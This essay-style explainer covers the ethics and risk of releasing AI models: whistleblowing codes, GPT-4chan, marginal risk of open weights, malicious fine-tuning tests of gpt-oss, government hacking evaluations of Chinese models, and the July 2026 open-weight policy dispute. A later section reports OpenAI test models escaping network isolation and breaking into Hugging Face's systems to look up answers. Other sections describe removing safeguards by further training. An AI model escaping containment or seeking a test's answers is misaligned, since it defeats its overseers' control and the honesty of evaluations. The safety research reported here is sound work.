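But if the framework lets executives overrule the testers, she may have no broken rule to report. She could argue that the release violates the ACM code itself because it is likely to cause harm. But she and her managers disagree about whether harm is likely, and the code can't settle that.

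The IEEE clause applies whenever a model "might" endanger the public, and almost any highly capable model might. An engineer who took the clause literally would have to disclose something about nearly every release, and the public would struggle to pick out the serious warnings.

She also has to decide how much to disclose. Publishing the exact prompts that defeated the safeguards could help people misuse the model, which would conflict with the duty to avoid harm. Saying only that the model failed a test would reveal much less, but it would still disclose confidential information. ACM's exception for appropriate authorities fits a regulator better than a newspaper. Neither code determines whether the law would protect her.

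The kind of release affects how urgent the researcher's decision is. If the company plans only to sell access, it can withdraw the model after launch, although users may do harm in the meantime. If it plans to publish the weights, it won't be able to recall them, so she has to persuade someone before next week. She would have the best case for going to an authority quickly if the company was about to publish weights in clear breach of its own rules and had ignored her internal report.

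### Why the codes bind weakly

AI researchers don't need a licence, so no professional body can stop them from working, whereas a doctor who seriously violates professional standards can lose the licence to practise. Many AI researchers also never join ACM or IEEE.

ACM can discipline only its members. According to its enforcement procedures, penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans from conferences and ACM publications. If a case reaches a hearing before the full Council, a sanction needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. ACM can decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the dispute, as an employer often would.

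ACM's complaint procedure is far too slow for the engineer, who has a week, because ACM aims to finish its preliminary inquiry within six months. She could complain about an executive who belongs to ACM, but not about the company. ACM considers retaliation against people who report in good faith a violation of its code, but it can't reinstate a dismissed employee. Known sanctions are rare, though ACM keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it punishes anyone. NeurIPS can reject a paper, but that doesn't prevent a release, because a company can release a model without submitting a paper.

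The codes can still be useful without strong penalties. ACM intends its code mainly to inspire and guide, and an employee's objection is harder to dismiss when it is based on a published professional standard rather than only on personal conscience. Employers could also write the same duties into their own policies, which would give them more force.

### What computer security and biology can offer

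The Partnership on AI noted that security research and biology had established norms for publishing dangerous findings, while rapid progress had given the AI community less time to develop its own.

The main practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the company can't ignore them indefinitely. In 2017, researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected most modern processors. The public learned of them in January 2018, after companies had spent months working on fixes.

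Coordinated disclosure works well for a jailbreak in a closed model, and under the NeurIPS code, authors who expose a security flaw should already follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. The approach works less well for open-weight models because a fix may never reach existing copies.

An outside security researcher who finds a flaw can usually publish it once the disclosure deadline passes, which puts pressure on the company to fix it, but the engineer is an employee who has agreed to keep the company's information confidential. And if the problem is that the model is very good at something dangerous, there may be no simple fix to wait for.

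Biologists call research dual-use if it could do both good and serious harm. In December 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that two papers about making bird flu spread between ferrets leave out important details. The board reversed its position in March 2012, after the researchers revised the papers, and both were published later that year. The delay gave experts outside the research teams a chance to weigh the benefits of publication against the danger.

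AI companies could adopt that kind of outside review, and could start it before training, as the Partnership on AI suggested for research projects. But governments can attach conditions to much of the biology they review because they fund it, whereas the largest AI developers pay for their own work. Biosecurity reviewers can also examine a particular pathogen and experiment, while a general-purpose model has a vast range of uses. Removing one dangerous ability from a finished model is also harder than removing a method from a paper.

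### GPT-4chan

AI researchers have occasionally tried to enforce a norm themselves by publicly condemning a colleague. On 3 June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from a message board full of racist and other hateful speech. He had also used the model to run undisclosed bots that wrote more than 30,000 posts on that board over a few days. He then put the weights on Hugging Face, where people downloaded them more than 1,400 times (The Gradient, 2022).

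In *Decision to Post*, Hugging Face user KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post so much unfiltered text. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, because it exposed people, some of them probably teenagers, to harmful content without their consent. She wanted Hugging Face to give the weights only to registered researchers who had described their project, as medical databases do.

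Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, disapproved of the experiment but at first kept the model online because he thought it could help researchers study hateful text and the limits of existing tests. The company then restricted access and soon disabled it, but other people had already posted copies elsewhere.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter condemning the deployment. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that 360 people had signed it by 5 July, including employees of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. The signatories accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They condemned Kilcher for using the model to post deceptively and said his actions "deserve censure".

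Kilcher had defended himself before the letter appeared. He challenged critics to name an actual harm that people could not also cause with GPT-2, with GPT-J (the open-weight model he had started from) or with a simple list of swear words. He pointed out that he had not published the code for his bots and that most websites would block automated posting. He also argued that people on that message board expected bots and offensive language.

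Kilcher's argument about existing models gives some support to his release of the weights, since others could have trained a similar model. The Gradient replied that he had saved them the work, and that he could have shared the model privately with researchers. A Hugging Face employee confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when its tool for restricting access was not ready.

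Kilcher's defence is much weaker for the secret posting. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, argued in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the harm was obviously foreseeable, so Kilcher could not excuse himself by demanding proof that it had already happened.

The letter's signatories risked little, since condemning someone outside the large companies is easier than condemning one's own employer. But Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse after criticising the project. Kilcher condemned the abuse.

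The letter made the signatories' standard public, but it came after Hugging Face had disabled the model. Hugging Face could limit access because it hosted the weights, but even it could not remove the other copies.

### Recent pledges and the EU's code for developers

The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of large AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter is about the pace of the whole field, so it gives little guidance to an engineer who objects to one release.

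The European Union has asked companies to make it safer for employees to object. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says these commitments are relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

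Under the chapter, as CSET describes it, companies should periodically tell employees about their whistleblower protection policy, allow them to challenge decisions about systemic risk internally, and commit not to retaliate against those who take concerns about such risks to oversight authorities. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to properly.

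If the engineer's employer had signed the code, she could challenge the release inside the company and cite its promise not to punish her for going to an oversight authority. As CSET describes it, the promise does not cover going to journalists. It also does not let her delay the release while anyone considers her complaint. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act's requirements.

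## How much risk does releasing a model's weights add?

Someone planning a crime can already use a search engine, a textbook, an older open-weight model, or a closed model whose safeguards they know how to bypass. A new open-weight model adds risk only if it lets people do harm they could not otherwise have done, or makes harm easier to carry out or more likely to succeed. Researchers call this added risk the marginal risk of the release.

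### The comparison, with an example

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the expected harm if the developer publishes them minus the expected harm if it does not. Theரbaseline without release includes the harm people will do with closed models, older open-weight models and ordinary tools. Closed models add to this baseline only to the extent that attackers can get past their safeguards. Thieves could also steal and circulate a closed model's weights, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Published weights can also help defenders find and fix flaws, and any harm this prevents is subtracted from the marginal risk.

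Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers using existing tools carry out six serious attacks a month and would carry out ten if a developer released its new model's weights. The release would then add four attacks a month. Suppose also that other developers' open-weight models trail the new one by three months. In three months, one of those developers will probably release an equally capable model, and attackers will reach ten attacks a month anyway. The first release therefore adds about 12 attacks, four in each of the three months. Attackers will keep misusing the first model after that, but without it they would have misused the competitor's model instead.

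The result depends heavily on when competitors would have published an equally capable model. If none would have done so for two years, the same release adds 96 attacks. These extra attacks also come early, before defenders have adjusted, so they may do more damage than the same number would later. Competitors can also study the published weights and build on them, so the next, stronger model may arrive sooner.

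Marginal risk can also mislead over a series of releases because small increases can add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten releases allows four more attacks a month than the one before it, the tenth allows 40 more a month than were possible before the first, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

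Developers of open-weight models used to estimate the danger mainly by checking how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can train further. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could.

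They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

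The comparison models were three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, the maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. It did better than human experts at long written answers but worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on these and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

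The hacking version hardly improved. It did no better than o3 on any test, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would risk discovery.

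Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the team published enough about the comparison for outsiders to see where it might be wrong. The team did not give the competing open-weight models the same malicious training. Attackers could therefore already do more with those models than their scores reflect, so the comparison overstates the risk that gpt-oss added.

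The comparison with o3 could also understate the risk that releasing gpt-oss adds. In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what a determined attacker might get out of it. If o3's safeguards stop many attackers, people can do less harm with o3 than its score implies, and gpt-oss adds more risk. The team's training dataset was also fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, so an attacker with better data might have made more progress.

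### Government tests of Chinese models

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested several of them. It found in November 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. GLM-5.2 was similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

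Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested its hacking abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of the two main tests, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

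The other test was to take over a simulated company network completely, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes took this as evidence that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers had built in, so real networks are often harder to attack.

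These scores also give a rough idea of GLM-5.2's marginal risk. Kimi K3 did better on both tests, and its weights were due about six weeks after GLM-5.2's. As in the earlier example, publishing GLM-5.2 added hacking risk mainly during those six weeks, if Moonshot AI would have released Kimi K3 at the same time even without GLM-5.2's release.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating one. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI may have seen more refusals because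 of differences in how the tasks were worded.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its refusals or training it further, both of which OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. CAISI's results therefore indicate what an attacker gets by downloading the model and prompting it, and a skilled team could get more.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary widely. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, estimated the gap in general ability at 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

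One reason the two figures differ is that open-weight models trail further in some skills than in others. In May, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by an average of only four months in general ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, got a similar 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

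The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 sets of tests and puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but at eight to ten months on private ones. A model may have seen public questions during training, or its developer may have tuned it to do well on them. Z.ai, for instance, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

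The figure also changes over time. Raschka counts the days between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model appeared in the following weeks, so the gap grew by a day each day until it reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. Raschka leaves out closed models that companies have not released to the public, so the gap to the strongest existing model is probably larger.

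Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier range from about two months to eight. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index of ability and puts the gap at 2.2 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at five months on short hacking tasks and at least seven on a simulated company network. CAISI estimated eight months across tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

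All these figures measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The worked example depends instead on how long another developer takes to publish an equally capable open-weight model, which was about six weeks for GLM-5.2. The lag behind closed models matters because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI estimated that defenders had four to seven months to do this in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made that April. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October may partly reflect that jump.

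Few attackers have the hardware to run Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla recommends using at least 64 specialised chips. But attackers can rent access instead. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. A company that rents out the model can add its own filters and watch for misuse, so an attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware.

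### What test scores can't show

None of these studies measured harm. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless questions about skills an attacker would also need. A high score means that a model can provide useful information, but an attacker must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid attention. The tests on simulated networks were closer to a real attack, but the networks had no defenders, so the results can't show how often a real attack would succeed.

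Test results can also make a model look safer than it is. Attackers may have better tools than the testers, or may use a model for the one step they can't do. The simulated network test measures whether a model can attack alone, so it wouldn't show that a model makes a skilled human attacker twice as fast.

Epoch AI ran one of the more realistic tests in October 2026, using real software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each to produce. This research doesn't show how many criminals would do the same or how many users they would compromise before the update arrived.

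In principle, a human uplift trial measures marginal risk more directly. Researchers give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do at a safe substitute for a dangerous task. The second group provides the baseline that a test score lacks. But these trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply only to people like the volunteers. Zhang found that developers often do not specify what kind of attacker they mean. This omission can make results hard to interpret, because help that would greatly improve a novice's chances may be worthless to a government laboratory.

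### Documented misuse

In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They added that this did not prove the models were safe, since they were improving quickly. Their statement predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are much better at hacking than the open-weight models of that time.

People have misused open-weight models in less catastrophic ways. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such images on their own computers with open-source image generators. Yannic Kilcher used open weights to build GPT-4chan, the model behind his undisclosed bots. Özcan and colleagues also mention allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

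Closed models have also been misused for more elaborate hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks.

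These cases don't show that attackers prefer closed models, because misuse of open-weight models is harder to detect. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the group's requests passed through its servers, and it could then ban the accounts and warn the victims. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no record of the requests. Investigators may find the damage without learning whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

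Open weights may also have enabled some of the misuse that developers of closed models record. Attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses it shares with similar closed models, then use them to get past a closed model's safeguards. Available incident counts therefore can't show which kind of model people misuse more. The abuse images are good evidence that open weights have contributed to serious harm, because making them takes little skill and no rare materials. Evidence about mass-casualty attacks still comes almost entirely from tests.

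### What developers can do before publishing weights

Before release, a developer can attack its own model, as OpenAI did, or give outside auditors full access to the weights so that they can attack it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats tests under malicious training as a necessary step before an open release. Such tests help a developer decide whether to publish the weights, but they don't make the weights safer.

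The usual protection is to train a model to refuse, but this is weak. People routinely post "uncensored" versions of popular open-weight models, so an attacker with little skill can download a copy with the safeguards already removed. Other methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but they often only hide it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge.

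Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and saw the same amount of text, but for some of them the researchers first removed documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two suspect terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of those documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

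The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models still scored poorly on questions about the subject, while protections that developers add after training had failed more than ten times sooner. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

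This is among the strongest results for any protection of open weights, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the protections O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with documents supplied in the prompt. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge. The further training used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, so a well-funded attacker could train on much more if they could find enough relevant text.

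OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the data may leave a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost everything on the dangerous topics. Filtering would probably be harder for hacking, which relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

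Researchers have trained small models that store selected abilities in separate modules, so that a developer could leave out the dangerous ones and publish the rest. Others are working on encryption that would let only authorised users run or alter a model. Nobody has yet shown that either approach works on a model as large as the best current ones. Developers can also publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but an attacker can switch it off.

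A developer can also stage a release and publish the weights last, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework. The delay gave the partners time to prepare, but it did not remove the model's hacking ability, and Epoch AI used the model to produce its Firefox attacks that October.

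## What are the arguments for open and for closed release?

Measuring risk isn't enough to settle whether a developer should publish a model's weights, because people also disagree about how much competition and independence matter, and about how to act when nobody knows what a new model will make possible. In July 2026 much of the American AI industry argued publicly about this.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

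The dispute followed the launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban advanced Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American users without a licence. The White House also accused Moonshot of distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Moonshot denied the accusation, and several researchers doubted it was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media.

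Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Meta, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's own position on 27 July.

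Neither text supports banning open weights, and both accept that a developer can't take them back once they are released. Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Both texts also call for targeted measures against companies that unlawfully copy closed models, though the signatories were more concerned with protecting ordinary distillation, and Amodei with stopping it on an industrial scale.

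Amodei did not accept the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories favoured testing too, but wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm outside the laboratory, the protections would come too late for weights already public.

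Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build a stronger model than any American one, perhaps in secret, and use it for military superiority or repression. That risk had little to do with open weights, and he wanted to prevent it with tighter controls on advanced chips.

### Scrutiny, competition and control

Developers overlook flaws in their own models, and outsiders with the weights can examine and alter a model in ways ordinary customers can't. The signatories concluded that publishing weights leads people to find more flaws and build better safeguards, as they believe it has with open-source software. Some researchers depend on open weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

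But finding a flaw in a model doesn't fix the copies people already have. Most users of open-source software want the repaired version, whereas someone who plans to misuse a model has no reason to replace a copy that suits them. Weights are also much harder to inspect than code, because programmers can read code, but nobody can yet read most of what a large model has learned. A developer can show its weights to auditors without publishing them, though this is weaker than open scrutiny if the developer chooses the auditors and decides what they may report.

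One argument for open release is that it increases competition. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and if they all keep their weights private, everyone else has to buy from them. If one publishes its weights, any company with enough hardware can run the model, adapt it and sell access, which should push prices down.

Competition is a good reason to want strong open-weight models, but it doesn't justify publishing every model regardless of what it can do. A model a few months behind the best can still hold prices down. Developers can also publish weights under a licence that limits competition. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

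Users' control over models became a practical concern in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after the US export order. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the British government then began to assess the damage that losing access to American models would cause. Nobody can remotely switch off weights that a user already has. An organisation that can't risk losing its model, or can't let its data leave its premises, has a strong reason to use open weights. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the example of legally privileged documents.

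Having a model's weights gives a user only limited control, because the user can't see everything that training put into them. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Many organisations that need control don't need the most capable model available. Their needs are a reason to publish models without dangerous abilities, which Amodei himself called "a public good".

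### Access for defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

The signatories also argued that open weights help defenders. With a third premise added from Hugging Face, the full argument runs:

1. Attackers use advanced AI models.
2. Defenders need models of similar ability to keep up with them.
3. Closed models refuse some defensive work because they can't distinguish it from an attack.
4. Defenders therefore need open-weight models.

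Hugging Face drew the third premise from a break-in that same month. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills on very hard problems, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure what they were capable of. It had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

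Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Its staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions with closed models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

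The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders even if its developer never releases it. It also supports the premise about refusals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

The incident does not show that publishing the research model's weights would have been safer. Anyone who downloaded them could have run the model with few safeguards, as OpenAI did, and deliberately directed it at a target. According to OpenAI (2026), the company deactivated and encrypted the model after the break-in. It could not have done that to copies on other people's computers. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware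 before an attack.

A closed developer can reply that it will relax its safeguards for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI has a programme that does this, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to its models to find and fix software flaws. If such programmes were quick to join and open to small organisations, defenders would need open weights much less. But OpenAI added Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in the industry, to its programme only after the break-in.

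### Power in the hands of a few companies

If AI eventually does much of the work of businesses and governments, whoever controls the best models will have great power over everyone else. If only a few companies have the weights, their executives and the governments that regulate them decide who may use the models and for what. Publishing the weights takes that decision away from them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote in August that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

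Kahn reports that Amodei agreed AI tends to concentrate economic power but said open models only partly solve the problem because training and running them takes so much computing power. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The owners of large data centres would keep much of their power even if every model's weights were public.

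Governments can also limit corporate power by law. Kahn argues that carmakers and restaurants follow safety rules and still have plenty of competitors. This won't reassure people who fear the government as much as the companies. In June, American officials decided within weeks who could use two of the world's best models, which they could not have done if the weights had been public.

### Irreversible release and removable safeguards

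Tests can miss a dangerous ability, and people often discover new uses for a model after its release. Developers who are unsure how dangerous a model is therefore have a reason to wait, because they can publish the weights later but can't undo publishing them.

Waiting also deprives researchers and defenders of the model in the meantime, and it may achieve little if a competitor is about to publish something just as capable. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that researchers should ignore that possibility when deciding, because everyone in a field can use the same excuse. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible for people setting a norm, but less convincing to a single company that expects its competitors to ignore the norm, because the company would put itself at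 a disadvantage by holding back and comparable weights would be released anyway.

A second reason to withhold weights is that anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. Safeguards stop some misuse of closed models, so publishing weights should lead to more misuse. Some open-weight models have hardly any safeguards in the first place. Just Security reports that in a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

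Mishcon de Reya replies that a vendor's safeguards mainly restrict people who follow the rules. Governments and well-funded criminals can train their own models or steal someone else's. But the firm accepts that withholding weights makes misuse harder for less capable attackers, and there may be many more of those. Shevlane and Dafoe expect published research to be most helpful to people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. The argument from safeguards is therefore strongest if many would-be attackers have some skill but little money.

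Neither argument gives much support for banning American companies from using Chinese models. As Amodei wrote, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

### When attack is easier than defence

Publishing dangerous knowledge can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the relation between these effects the offence-defence balance. To estimate it, they ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and could use it. They also ask whether defenders would have known about the problem without publication, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

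By these criteria, openness suits software flaws well. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw on their own, so secrecy gives limited protection. Programmers can often write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. If the finder gives the software's maker time to prepare, publishing the flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers.

Physical locks are a harder case. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only simple fix was to stop using master keys, and people would have had to replace locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

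Knowing how to make a dangerous virus can help attackers far more than defenders. It may not help anyone make a vaccine, and scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV. Amodei makes the same point about AI. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

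The argument for withholding a general-purpose model is that it may help people in every field at once, including fields where defence is slow or impossible. Even if publishing its weights made software safer, the harm in biology could outweigh the benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI would also be hard to defend against because they exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, a habit that software updates can't change.

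Shevlane and Dafoe were tentative about how widely this argument applies. They suggested that publishing AI research would reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth. Their article is from 2020, when the main example was GPT-2.

Supporters of open weights reply that a developer could remove a model's dangerous knowledge of biology and publish the rest. Filtering the training data has worked in small models, and Amodei called recent research on modular training promising. If these methods work on the largest models, the biology argument for closed release will be much weaker. Until someone shows that they do, how openly a whole model is released has to depend on the most dangerous field it can help with.

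### Who gains from each position

Nearly everyone in the July dispute had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services, and that many signatories wanted to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models themselves. Anthropic makes its money from closed models, and the White House had accused Moonshot of copying one of them. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which here means using fear of AI to get rules that only the largest companies can easily follow.

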